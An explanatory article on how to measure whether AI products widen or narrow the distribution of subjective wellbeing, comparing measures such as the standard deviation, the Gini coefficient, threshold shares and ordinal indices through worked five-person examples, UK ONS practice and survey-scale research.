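# Measuring whether AI deployment widens or narrows the distribution of wellbeing

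## What it means for AI to widen or narrow the spread of wellbeing

Subjective wellbeing is how people rate their own lives or feelings, usually in surveys. By 2023, close to 90% of the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asked about life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). News coverage usually focuses on the average. But people in the same country give very different answers, and the distance between those answers, which researchers call the dispersion or spread of wellbeing, can grow or shrink regardless of how the average changes. An AI product widens the spread if people's scores lie further apart with the product than they would without it, and narrows the spread if they lie closer together.

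Most research on inequality deals with income and wealth. A 2016 column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about their research, argued that if wellbeing is a better measure of how people fare than income is, its spread should be the better measure of inequality, and should reflect the combined effect of many separate inequalities. Another reason to measure wellbeing when studying AI is that much of what a companion chatbot does to a person, good or bad, never shows up in their pay.

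### How surveys measure wellbeing

The standard question is about life satisfaction. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) words it as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", and people answer from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). In most countries, the polling company Gallup asks about a thousand people a year a closely related question, known as the Cantril ladder. Respondents picture a ladder that runs from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and name the step they stand on now. Rankings of countries by the two questions correlate at 0.94.

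Other questions ask about feelings. The OECD recommends asking people how happy, worried, calm or sad they felt yesterday, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Gallup asks only for a yes or no. Its *State of the World's Emotional Health 2026* (2026) reports that in 2025, 38% of people worldwide had felt worry during a lot of the previous day, 36% stress and 26% sadness. Yes-or-no answers are nearly useless for studying spread, because the share of yeses fully determines the distribution. Scores from 0 to 10 don't have that problem, but yesterday may have been an unusual day. The OECD wants at least 2,000 respondents, and ideally 5,000, so that unusual days don't distort the totals. Good and bad days cancel out in an average, but not in the spread. Someone whose dog died yesterday and someone who got engaged will score far apart even if their lives are generally about equally good.

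Mental health scales cover a longer period, usually the past two weeks. The PHQ-4 has four questions on anxiety and low mood and is scored from 0 to 12, with higher scores meaning more distress. The WHO-5 has five positive statements ("I have felt cheerful and in good spirits") and is scored from 0 to 100, with scores below 50 counting as low. The PHQ-4 is limited for studying the spread of wellbeing in a whole population because people who are getting by and people who are flourishing both score near 0. If a product made contented people happier, their PHQ-4 scores would barely change.

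That leaves life satisfaction and the ladder as the natural starting point, though whether the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 8 to 9 is a real question. The chapter *The Inequality of Wellbeing*, published by Cambridge University Press, gives the worldwide distribution of ladder scores from the Gallup World Poll of 2015–17:

| Step on the ladder | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
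|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| % of the world's adults (rounded) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 25 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 3 | 5 |

The mean was 5.3. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, was 2.3. About a third of adults placed themselves on step 4 or lower, which the OECD counts as low life satisfaction. The least happy tenth of humanity averaged 1.1 and the happiest tenth 9.2.

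Differences between countries account for only 22% of this variance (the standard deviation squared), and differences between people within the same country account for the other 78%. Sex explains even less, since women's average was only 0.09 points above men's. An assessment of an AI product that only compared countries with each other, or men with women, could therefore find no change in those gaps even if the overall spread had changed a lot.

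Gallup's *More People Globally Living Better Lives* reports a 2024 ladder score of 5.9. This is the score of the median country, not the average person, so it does not mean that the world has gained 0.6 points. The same release reports that 33% of adults are "thriving" in the median country but 28% are worldwide, because the worldwide figure counts India and China in proportion to their populations.

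### Five people and two products

Suppose a population of five people has life satisfaction scores of 2, 5, 7, 8 and 8. They are more satisfied on average than the world was, but the spread of their scores is almost exactly the same. Now suppose they get one of two AI products. Product A raises the least satisfied person from 2 to 3. Product B raises one of the most satisfied from 8 to 10.

| | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
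|---|---|---|---|
| No product | 2, 5, 7, 8, 8 | 6.0 | 2.28 |
| Product A | 3, 5, 7, 8, 8 | 6.2 | 1.94 |
| Product B | 2, 5, 7, 8, 10 | 6.4 | 2.73 |

B raises average wellbeing twice as much as A, so a company that tracked only the average would ship B. But B widens the spread of wellbeing, while A narrows it. Deciding which product is better requires a welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's wellbeing into one number for ranking outcomes, and people disagree about what that rule should be.

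Nor is a narrower spread good in itself. A product that dragged the three most satisfied people down to 6 would bring the standard deviation to 1.55, well below what A achieves, and nobody would be better off. The spread only means something next to the mean. (The standard deviation is also just one of several measures of spread, and the choice among them matters.)

The effects in the example are larger than we should expect in practice. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, compared national ladder averages for 2023–2025 with those for 2006–2010 and found that 21 of 136 countries had gained a point or more. A real product that permanently moved anyone's score by a full point would be remarkable, and researchers measuring its effect on a whole population should expect hundredths of a point.

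### With the product and without it

The table compares the same population at the same time, with and without the product. *Distributional Impact Analysis* (Bedoya, Bittarello and colleagues, 2018), a guide to evaluating social programmes, defines a programme's impact on the distribution of outcomes in this way. The distributional effect of an AI product is then the difference it makes to the whole distribution of wellbeing, not only to its mean.

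Surveys from earlier years allow a before-and-after comparison, but it can't isolate AI's effect because the spread of wellbeing also changes for other reasons. Between 2006 and 2018 it rose in most countries, especially sharply in North America and sub-Saharan Africa, and fell in Europe. Chatbots didn't cause these changes, since hardly anyone used them before 2022. If a popular chatbot had come out in 2006, researchers comparing wellbeing before and after would have wrongly attributed both the rise in North America and the fall in Europe to it.

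A study also needs to define "without the product". If a chatbot disappeared, some of its users would turn to a rival, some to a search engine or a friend, and some to nothing. A company deciding whether to release an update wants to compare it with the previous version. A government worried about AI in general wants a comparison with something much closer to a world without AI, which is far harder to observe.

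The population must also include people who do not use the product. If only the top three of the same five people adopt a new assistant, and it lifts the person at 7 to 8, the standard deviation among users falls from 0.47 to zero. The company could truthfully report that its product evens out wellbeing among its customers. Across all five people, whose scores are now 2, 5, 8, 8 and 8, the standard deviation has risen from 2.28 to 2.40. This matters in practice because most randomised trials draw their subjects from people who applied to take part. Bedoya and colleagues note that evaluators usually treat such applicants as the whole population of interest.

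### The same spread, different people

A change in the distribution of wellbeing is different from the distribution of individual changes, though the two are easy to confuse. If two people score 4 and 8 on life satisfaction and swap scores after a product arrives, the mean, the standard deviation, and any other measure based only on the collection of scores stay the same, yet one person's score has halved.

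Bedoya and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fictional class of five students who take finance lessons. Without the lessons, the students would have scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1 on a test. With them, they score 2, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The average gain is 1.6 and the median score rises by 2, from 2 to 4, but the median gain is 1. The figures differ because of the last student, who would have tied for the lowest score but instead gets the highest.

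They split each person's change into two parts. Let τ₀ be a person's rank without the programme and τ₁ their rank with it, and let q₀ and q₁ give the score found at any rank in the two distributions. Then

individual change = [q₁(τ₁) − q₀(τ₁)] + [q₀(τ₁) − q₀(τ₀)]

The first bracket is the change in the score at a given rank, and the second is what the person gains or loses by moving to another rank. For the last student, the first bracket is 1, because the top score rose from 4 to 5, and the second is 3, the gain from climbing from the bottom to the top of the old distribution. For the two people who swapped places, the first bracket is zero, so the second accounts for the whole change in each person's score.

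A randomised trial can measure how an AI product changes the spread of wellbeing by comparing the standard deviation in the group that has the product with that in the group that does not. But even a perfect trial cannot show how each person would have scored in the other group, because nobody is in both. Following the same people over time does not fully solve this, since one must still assume how each of them would have fared without the product.

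Kim, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, rank people by how much they benefited and test, for each place in the ranking, whether the person there gained more than a given amount. Setting that amount to zero gives a lower bound on the number who benefited at all. Applied to a trial of teacher training with 164 trained teachers, their method suggests that roughly half gained, though this does not mean that the other half lost. A poorer choice of test on the same data would have suggested that only a small minority gained.

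Losses matter most when they fall on people who were already badly off. *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2023) highlights people who would have been below some low threshold anyway and whom the treatment pushes further down. Summary statistics can improve even when something close to this happens. If a product moved the five people from 2, 5, 7, 8, 8 to 6, 4, 7, 8, 8, the mean would rise to 6.6 and the standard deviation would fall to 1.50, both better than Product A's results, but the second least satisfied person would lose a point and become the least satisfied.

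### Three routes from AI to the spread

AI can change the spread of wellbeing through who adopts it, who gains from using it, and what happens to people who do not use it.

An app can help its least satisfied users most and still widen the gap between them and more satisfied people if there is an adoption gap, a difference between groups in how many of them use AI. Suppose an app raises satisfaction by one point for its least satisfied users and half a point for its most satisfied users, but only a fifth of the least satisfied people use it, compared with four fifths of the most satisfied. The average gain is then 0.2 points across the least satisfied group and 0.4 across the most satisfied. A trial that compares everyone offered the app with everyone not offered it measures only the combined effect of adoption and users' gains. Bedoya and colleagues advise analysing the two separately. This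 matters for an AI product because cheaper access might close an adoption gap but wouldn't fix an app that fails the people who use it.

Unequal gains from use are harder to measure. Data on social media, an older and better-studied technology, hint at how such gains might look. Helliwell and colleagues report that among 15-year-olds in 47 countries, very heavy use of the internet for any activity is associated with lower life satisfaction, more strongly for girls, though this may be because unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

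Studies most easily miss AI's effect on people who don't use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with real incentives to estimate what TikTok and Instagram are worth to college students. By the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, both platforms made students better off. Once the researchers counted the harm to people who stay off a platform while others are on it, the estimates turned negative, and active users preferred that the platforms did not exist. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, students valued TikTok 33% more, and Instagram 24% more, when their peers were on it. These are students' valuations, not life satisfaction scores, and the numbers can't be assumed to hold for chatbots, but the mechanism could. For example,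 a job applicant who writes their own cover letter competes with applicants who had chatbots write theirs.

Harm to non-users also makes comparisons between users and non-users misleading. Suppose a product leaves its users' wellbeing at 7 and lowers everyone else's from 7 to 6. In a study comparing the two groups, the product would appear to raise wellbeing by one point, even though it helped nobody.

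Some non-users don't compete with users at all. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies published by the end of 2024, including 768 on wellbeing, defined broadly to include health, jobs and inequality. Only 1% of the wellbeing studies examined the effects of building and running AI, such as precarious data work in poorer countries or the burdens on communities where companies extract materials and locate infrastructure. Hardly any studies dealt with subjective wellbeing, and 54% of the wellbeing studies were conceptual, with no data of their own. Of those on inequality, 57% took a negative view of AI's effect, but this figure reflects the authors' outlooks rather than measured wellbeing scores.

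## How the UK looked for a measure of wellbeing inequality

Most academic studies of wellbeing inequality use the standard deviation, and few explain why. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's official statistics agency, wanted an inequality figure to publish next to average wellbeing, and commissioned the New Economics Foundation, a London think tank, to recommend one. The foundation's 2018 study advised against the standard deviation, although its consulting arm, NEF Consulting, had used it in *Measuring wellbeing inequality in Britain* (2017) to compare 143 local authorities.

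### Three reasons to care

The New Economics Foundation's *Measuring wellbeing inequality* draws on interviews with people who have a professional interest in wellbeing, a roundtable, and an online survey that non-experts could also answer. It groups the responses into three reasons for caring about wellbeing inequality. Dispersion aversion is the view that large differences between people's lives are bad in themselves. Suffering aversion gives special status to people whose wellbeing is below some threshold. Weighted universalism values gains for everyone, but more so for people with low wellbeing.

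According to the ONS's summary of the study, participants held all three views to some degree, and weighted universalism was the most widely shared. Participants were people interested enough to reply to a consultation, so the study doesn't show how common each view is among the British public. But it was enough to rule out the standard deviation as a headline figure, because people who care mainly about the worst off don't want a measure that changes just as much when the best off pull further ahead.

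David Tabor of the ONS explained the reasoning in Hey's *Measuring wellbeing inequalities* (2018), a post for the What Works Centre for Wellbeing, which collaborated on the study. With income, the top of the distribution matters because the pool is limited. Most participants thought wellbeing was different, since happier people do not take happiness from others, and Tabor concluded that measures should concentrate on the lowest 40%. (The premise is shakier for some technologies, as the experiments on TikTok and Instagram suggest.)

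The study ultimately recommended the percentage of people below a threshold over the average of the lowest 40% and an average that gives low scores more weight. The percentage is easy to explain and compute and, alongside the mean, reflects concern for the worst off.

### Five measures for five people

The choice is easier to judge with numbers, so we can reuse the five people from the earlier example, who score 2, 5, 7, 8 and 8 without a product.

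The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, starts from the gaps between pairs of people. Draw one of n people at random, draw again from all n, and work out the average gap between the two scores. The Gini is that average divided by twice the mean, m:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²m)

Without a product, the average gap is 2.4 and the mean is 6, so the Gini is 2.4/(2 × 6), or 0.20. The Gini is 0 when everyone has the same score, and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything.

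A percentile gap is the difference between the scores at two places in the ranking, such as the 25th and 75th percentiles. Among five people, these are the second-lowest and second-highest scores. The share below a threshold is the proportion of people who score at or below a cut-off, which the ONS sets at 4. The mean of the lowest 40% is, among five people, the average of the two lowest scores.

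| | No product | Product A | Product B | One extra point for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2, 5, 7, 8, 8 | 3, 5, 7, 8, 8 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 10 | 3, 6, 8, 9, 9 |
| Standard deviation | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.73 | 2.28 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Gap between 25th and 75th percentiles | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Share scoring 4 or less | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Mean of the lowest 40% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

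A lowers both the standard deviation and the Gini, while B raises them. A also raises the mean of the lowest 40%, but B leaves it unchanged because nobody in the bottom two gained from B. Someone who dislikes large gaps would therefore count the wider spread against B, while someone who cares only about the worst off would not object to it.

Neither product changes the percentile gap, because neither affects the second lowest or second highest person. Larger populations have a similar problem. On an eleven-step scale, a percentile usually stays the same or jumps by a whole point, so a product that shifts scores by hundredths of a point will rarely change the gap.

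### Relative and absolute inequality

In the last column of the table, everyone gains one point, so the gaps between people stay the same. The standard deviation does not change because it is an absolute measure, which depends only on differences in points. The Gini is a relative measure, which compares those differences with the mean, so it falls to 0.17, the same rounded figure as under Product A.

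Relative measures such as the Gini suit income because they stay the same when every income is divided by the same number. Kalmijn and Veenhoven (2005), in *Measuring Inequality of Happiness in Nations*, give the example of the Netherlands, where the switch to the euro divided the number on everyone's payslip by 2.2 without making incomes any more or less equal. A good measure of income inequality should not change in such a case. Life satisfaction isn't measured in a currency, so this reason for using a relative measure doesn't apply to it.

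The scale also has no natural zero, and this is their main objection to the Gini. A score of 8 does not mean twice as much satisfaction as a score of 4, and the zero is only a label. If a survey numbered the same eleven steps from 1 to 11, the five people would score 3, 6, 8, 9 and 9, and their Gini would drop from 0.20 to 0.17 although nothing in their lives had changed. If the survey instead recorded dissatisfaction, as 10 minus satisfaction, the Gini would be 0.30. The standard deviation is 2.28 in all three cases.

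The Gini coefficient treats wellbeing as a total that people hold shares of, and Kalmijn and Veenhoven doubt that such a total exists. They compare income to volume and happiness to temperature. When two liquids are poured together, their volumes add up, but mixing one at 40 degrees with one at 30 degrees does not produce a liquid at 70 degrees.

They tried nine statistics on invented populations of 100 people. In one population, half the people score 5 and half score 6. In another, half score 1 and half score 2. Both have a one-point gap, and so a standard deviation of 0.5, but the Gini is 0.05 in the first and 0.17 in the second. Five statistics, including the Gini, failed their tests. The other four passed about equally well: the standard deviation, the average distance from the mean, the average gap between pairs, and the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. They found no reason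 to stop using the standard deviation, but did not find that it was the best measure.

In practice, the choice between the standard deviation and the Gini often makes little difference. Sanders, Hey and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking about wellbeing inequality*, calculated several measures for the regions and nations of the UK and found a correlation above 0.97 between these two. Average wellbeing does not vary much across the UK, so dividing by it, as the Gini does, changes little. The choice matters more for an AI product that raises the average, since the Gini can then fall simply because everyone gained. It is defensible to consider a two-point gap worse between 2 and 4 than between 8 and 10, but it is better to state that view openly as a weight on low scores, as the Atkinson index does, than to rely on the Gini's division by the average.

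### The ceiling at 10

The standard deviation has a weakness of its own. Nobody can score above 10 or below 0, so the spread has a maximum that depends on the mean. Because no score x exceeds 10, x² is never more than 10x, and the average of x² is never more than 10m. The variance is the average of x² minus m², which gives

standard deviation ≤ √(m(10 − m))

The limit on the standard deviation is 5 when the mean is 5, 4 when the mean is 8, and 3 when it is 9. Kalmijn and Veenhoven didn't worry about this limit, since standard deviations in national surveys usually run from 1.3 to 2.5. But a population only reaches the limit if everyone scores either 0 or 10, and the top of the scale can distort the figures long before that. If a product raised the wellbeing of all five people by the equivalent of three points, they would report 5, 8, 10, 10 and 10, because two of them could not report an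 11. The standard deviation would fall from 2.28 to 1.96 even though the real gaps between them had not changed.

In *Inequality of Subjective Well-Being as a Comprehensive Measure of Inequality*, Goff, Helliwell and Mayraz (2016) used four surveys with more than three million answers, covering over 160 countries and, in one survey, the 50 American states. People in places with a wider spread of life satisfaction were less satisfied on average, even after the researchers adjusted for GDP per capita and personal characteristics such as age and marital status. A standard deviation one point lower went with satisfaction about one point higher, roughly the same difference as for a tripling of GDP per capita. The researchers don't claim that inequality causes the difference, and they worried that part of it might be an artefact of answers in happy populations bunching near the top of the scale.

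First they compared people who wanted smaller income differences with people who didn't. They reasoned that an artefact of the scale should be equally strong in both groups, but the link was clearly stronger among those who wanted smaller differences. This evidence is not conclusive, because a wider spread arithmetically puts people at the bottom further down. If dissatisfied people are also keener on redistribution, the same pattern could appear even if nobody minded the inequality.

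Their test with trust is more convincing. People trust each other less in places with a wider spread of satisfaction, and holding mean satisfaction constant barely weakened this link. The coefficient went from −0.25 to −0.21 in the European Social Survey and from −0.25 to −0.22 in the Gallup World Poll, and it stayed at −0.18 in the World Values Survey. If the spread were only a by-product of the mean, the link should have vanished.

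Finally, they calculated something close to a worst case. National distributions usually have a long tail of very dissatisfied people and no matching tail at the top. Goff and colleagues assumed that the top tail exists but the scale hides it, so that some people would answer 13 if they could. Under this assumption, the coefficient linking spread to satisfaction shrank from −0.21 to −0.15 in the European Social Survey and from −0.17 to −0.10 in the World Values Survey. They estimated that this artefact accounts for no more than a third of the link, though the second drop is nearer two fifths. The assumption is probably too pessimistic, since depression and anxiety can pull people far below everyone else, and it is hard to think of anything that lifts people as far above.

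The link also survived when they replaced the standard deviation with the share of people who do not give the most common answer, which requires no assumption about the size of the steps. (Kalmijn and Veenhoven had rejected this statistic as too crude to measure inequality, but it is useful as a check.)

So the ceiling doesn't rule out comparing countries by their standard deviations. But it could still mislead researchers in a trial of a single product, especially in a fairly satisfied population. According to the ONS's *Quality of life in the UK* (2023), 23.3% of UK adults had "very high" life satisfaction (a score of 9 or 10) in late 2022, so their scores could rise by at most one point. If the standard deviation falls in such a trial, researchers should check whether low scores rose or high scores were just too close to the maximum to rise much.

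### The case for counting misery

Suppose 80% of one country's people score 4 and 20% score 8, and in another country the proportions are reversed. The standard deviation is 1.6 in both, and Kalmijn and Veenhoven regard the two countries as equally unequal. They think that calling the first more unequal because most of its people are unhappy confuses the level of happiness with its spread, which they call "pseudo inequality".

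For people who care chiefly about misery, the example is a reason to drop the standard deviation, which is identical for both countries even though four times as many people are struggling in the first. In *The measure that gets to the heart...* (2018), a post republished by the Centre for Thriving Places, Annie Quick, a senior researcher at the New Economics Foundation, argued that averages are not enough and that a just economy must put those who struggle most first.

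Kalmijn and Veenhoven could answer that the two countries' means, 4.8 and 7.2, already distinguish them. But Sanders and colleagues note that two populations can have the same mean and standard deviation and still differ in ways people care about. For example, if one person in a group of 32 scores 2, one scores 10 and the other thirty score 6, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1. Both would be the same if half the group scored 5 and half scored 7, but then no one would be in serious trouble, as the person who scores 2 is.

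A count of people below a threshold would pick that person out, but it misses gains that leave people below the threshold. In the five-person example, Product A helps the worst-off person, which is what weighted universalism values most, yet the share scoring 4 or less stays at 20%. In a large population some people would cross the line, but the measure would still miss most of the benefit. In the Gallup figures for 2015–17, about 32% of the world's adults stood on step 4 of the ladder or lower. A product that lifted all of them by one step would cut that share to 21%, but so would a product that lifted only the people on step 4. A company judged by this number alone would have little reason to help people who score 0 or 1. The mean of the lowest 40% does not have this flaw, and it seems the better choice for a product trial, which doesn't need a headline figure for the general public.

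People interviewed for the study suggested setting the threshold at 4, 5 or 6, and a higher threshold might identify people before their wellbeing becomes very low. When the ONS tested the alternatives on data for 2017, 40% of those scoring 0 to 4 described their health as bad or very bad, compared with 20% of those scoring 5 and 11% of those scoring 6. It concluded that people at 4 or below were a different group and kept the threshold at 4. The same figures could equally mean that health worsens steadily as scores fall, with no natural break.

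The cut-off also affects comparisons between groups. *Defining Low and High Scores*, a UK government analysis of 2011 data in its *Wellbeing* series, found that low life satisfaction was about twice as common among unemployed people as among employed people when "low" meant under 7. Other definitions changed the relative gap. Anyone testing an AI product should therefore choose the cut-off before seeing the results.

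### What the ONS reports now

Quick wrote in May 2018 that the ONS was adopting the recommendation. The ONS had already been publishing the share scoring 0 to 4 for years, but as late as May 2023 its quarterly bulletin led with the share of people with very high life satisfaction. The ONS shifted its focus to people with low wellbeing after a review of the national measures, according to the What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Progress beyond GDP using the updated UK measures of national wellbeing* (2023).

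Low life satisfaction is now one of seven headline measures that the ONS updates every quarter. The ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) puts it at 5.0% of adults in the first quarter of 2026, down from 6.4% in the second quarter of 2021. The World Wellbeing Movement (2026) uses a different threshold with ONS data and estimates that about one in eight UK adults live below what it calls the Happiness Poverty Line.

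The ONS figures come from household surveys, which leave out people in care homes and other communal housing, some of whom may be among the worst off. Between early 2019 and early 2026, average life satisfaction fell from 7.7 to 7.5, a statistically significant drop, while the headline measure, the share of people with low satisfaction, stayed about the same. That measure therefore needs to be reported with the mean. If a popular AI product made millions of fairly contented people slightly less content, the headline measure might not change.

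## Whether life satisfaction scores can bear measures of spread

The standard deviations in the five-person example assume that all steps on the life satisfaction scale are the same size, so that going from 2 to 3 is as big a change as going from 7 to 8. Survey answers don't establish this, because an answer of 8 shows only that someone considers themselves more satisfied than if they had answered 7, not how much more. Statisticians call a scale ordinal if its values are ordered but the steps between them may differ in size.

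Suppose that half of group P score 2 and half score 5, while half of group Q score 6 and half score 8. The standard deviation is 1.5 in P and 1 in Q, so P looks more unequal. But suppose each step between 6 and 8 represents three times as much satisfaction as the other steps, so that 8 counts as 12. Q's standard deviation is then 3, twice P's, although nobody has changed their answer. The ranking reverses once 8 counts as more than 9. Comparing averages is safer because Q, where everyone scores higher than everyone in P, has the higher average however we stretch the scale.

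The same problem can affect a single product. A Product C that lifts the second of our five people from 5 to 6 would slightly reduce the standard deviation, from 2.28 to 2.23, if all steps on the scale were equal. But if the steps between 2 and 5 are more than twice as large as the rest, the standard deviation rises, because the person at 2 pulls the mean so low that C moves the second person away from it. Products A and B don't have this problem. A lifts the lowest person, who remains the lowest, and B lifts someone at the top, so A narrows the spread and B widens it however the scale is stretched.

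### Measures that need only the order

In 2004, the economists Allison and Foster proposed comparing two groups by their cumulative shares, the share of people at or below each step of the scale. Their method works when the groups have the same median. One group is more spread out than the other if it has at least as large a share of people at or below each step under the median, and at least as large a share above the median step and above each higher step.

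Jenkins (2020), in *Comparing distributions of ordinal data*, applied this test to about 275,000 UK adults surveyed in 2015–17. The median score was 8 both for people who were separated, divorced or widowed and for single people who had never married. About 8% of the first group scored 4 or less, compared with under 6% of the second, and 26% scored 9 or 10, compared with 23%. The pattern held at every other step on the scale, so the first group is more unequal by any standard measure of spread around the median, however large the difference in satisfaction between one score and the next.

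This method can't rank P and Q, which have no common median. It couldn't rank married people against the other two groups either, because married people were more satisfied all the way up the scale. In such cases an analyst needs an index, and the result can depend on which one they choose. Jenkins found that married people were the least polarised of the three groups on an index that stressed low scores, but the most polarised on one that stressed high scores.

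The index of ordinal variation also uses cumulative shares. If F_k is the share of people at or below step k on a scale with K steps, then

index = 4/(K − 1) × Σ F_k(1 − F_k)

where the sum covers every step except the top one. The index is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when half the people are at each end. *Statistics of Ordinal Variation* proposes measures of this kind for studying inequality and cultural consensus. In group P, F_k is 0.5 at steps 2, 3 and 4, and either 0 or 1 elsewhere, so the sum is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75. With eleven steps, the index is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. For Q, only steps 6 and 7 count, and the index is 0.20.

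Relabelling 8 as 12 doesn't affect this index, but the index counts the steps between people's scores and gives each step the same weight, which is close to assuming that the steps are equal. It equals the average gap between pairs of people, which the Gini coefficient also uses, divided by the largest possible average gap.

Cowell and Flachaire, two economists who published their indices in 2017, dropped distance altogether. They measure a person's status, which in one version is the share of people who score the same or lower. Grimes, Jenkins and Tranquilli (2022), in *The Relationship Between Subjective Wellbeing and Subjective Wellbeing Inequality*, give the simplest index as

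I₀ = −(1/N) Σ ln sᵢ

where sᵢ is person i's status and N is the number of people. In P, the lower half have a status of 0.5 and the upper half a status of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the index is −0.5 × ln 0.5, or 0.35. Q has the same index, and no stretching can separate the two. But a group with half its people at 0 and half at 10 would also get 0.35.

| | P | Q | No product | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
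| Standard deviation, equal steps | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.73 |
| Index of ordinal variation | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Cowell–Flachaire index | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Product A leaves the Cowell–Flachaire index unchanged because the person it lifts from 2 to 3 still ranks last. In a large population the index would usually change, but it can rise even when some of the worst off gain. In Gallup's worldwide figures for 2015–17, lifting a third of the people on step 0 to step 1 would raise the index slightly, because those left on step 0 would have even lower status. The index is therefore a poor main measure for a product meant to help the worst off.

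### Replacing the standard deviation in real surveys

Goff, Helliwell and Mayraz found that people are less satisfied in countries where satisfaction is more widely spread. Grimes and colleagues tested this on 302,919 answers from six waves of the World Values Survey, and at first kept the standard deviation as the measure of spread. With nearly the same controls as the original study, they got a standardised coefficient of −0.15, compared with the original −0.17. When they controlled for fixed differences between countries, the coefficient shrank to −0.05 and was no longer statistically significant. When they also controlled for changes common to all countries, it was zero.

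They then tried nine measures of spread, keeping the controls for country and wave. The standard deviation and Allison and Foster's index showed no link with satisfaction. For the Cowell–Flachaire indices, the direction of the link depended on how status was defined. More inequality went with lower satisfaction when status meant the share of people scoring the same or higher, but with higher satisfaction when it meant the share scoring the same or lower.

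The two versions differ when a distribution is lopsided, so Grimes and colleagues used the average of the two to represent inequality and half the difference between them to represent skewness. Only skewness had a clear link with satisfaction. People were less satisfied where scores bunched near the bottom with a tail at the top, and more satisfied where scores bunched near the top. The researchers acknowledge that this may be little more than arithmetic, because a country with many low scorers will tend to have a low average. The result that held across all nine measures was that satisfaction tended to be lower when income inequality rose within a country.

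Their data also show how much information an order-only index can discard. In the survey's third wave, the UK and Venezuela had identical values on both versions of the Cowell–Flachaire index, yet the standard deviation was 1.95 in the UK and 3.00 in Venezuela. Few people comparing the two distributions would say that life satisfaction was as unequal in the UK as in Venezuela.

*Measuring well-being dispersion on discrete rating scales* (2020) reviews sixteen measures, runs them on more than 92,000 simulated distributions, and applies them to four years of the Dutch Social Cohesion and Well-Being Survey. In the simulations, the measures tended to rise and fall together but did not rank distributions identically. The study recommends the index of ordinal variation because it requires fewer assumptions than the standard deviation and the Gini, which had no advantage over it. In the Dutch data,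 only the Atkinson index, set to weight low scores heavily, added information. The study suggests it as a supplement, though its results depend somewhat on how the scale's steps are numbered.

### Are averages any safer?

Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that the problem affects averages as well as measures of spread. They say survey answers can almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average, even if everyone uses the scale in the same way. Each answer covers a range of underlying happiness, and the survey doesn't show how people are distributed within that range or how far it extends.

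Researchers often fill this gap by assuming that underlying happiness follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose two groups have means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ on that assumption. Replacing each person's happiness h with exp(ch), where c is positive, keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. The average then becomes exp(cμ + ½c²σ²), which depends on the spread as well as the mean. The ranking flips at

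c = 2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₂² − σ₁²)

if the group with the lower mean has the wider spread. If it has the narrower spread, stretching the bottom of the scale does the same job. For example, if group 1 has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1, and group 2 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2, group 2 comes out happier once c exceeds 0.45. For comparison, a c of about 1.29 would make happiness in group 1 as skewed as income is in the United States.

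This applies unless the groups have exactly equal spreads, so an AI product that changes the spread of wellbeing also makes its effect on the average easier to dispute.

Bond and Lang (2018) reversed nine well-known findings in this way in their empirical appendix. One was that Americans did not become happier as the country grew richer. Stretching the bottom of the scale with a c of about 0.68 turned the slightly negative relationship positive, though it took a c of 2.25 to make it statistically significant at the 5% level. Where the data allowed, they also tested whether different groups used the scale in the same way, and rejected this every time.

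### How people space the steps

One reply is that a possible stretch of the scale may still be implausible. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked 1,127 people in the US and UK to rate their life satisfaction, then place sliders on a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The sliders started in random places to avoid suggesting equal spacing.

The measure of unevenness is the standard deviation of the ten gaps between neighbouring steps, divided by its largest possible value. It is 0 if all gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average was 0.17 among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, after adjustments for effort and for people who had meant to space the steps equally. About 36% said they had meant to. Asking people to rate their height from 0 to 10 and comparing the answers with their actual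 height gave 0.14.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-ran 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% could change sign if the response scale were stretched in any way that kept the answers in order, but only 25% could with stretches of the size people reported. Among the estimates that papers based their conclusions on, those significant at the 5% level almost never changed sign under stretches of that size. This answers Bond and Lang well on the direction of well-established effects, but less well on small effects. About 85% of the main estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance, and an AI product's effect on a whole population may well fall in that range.

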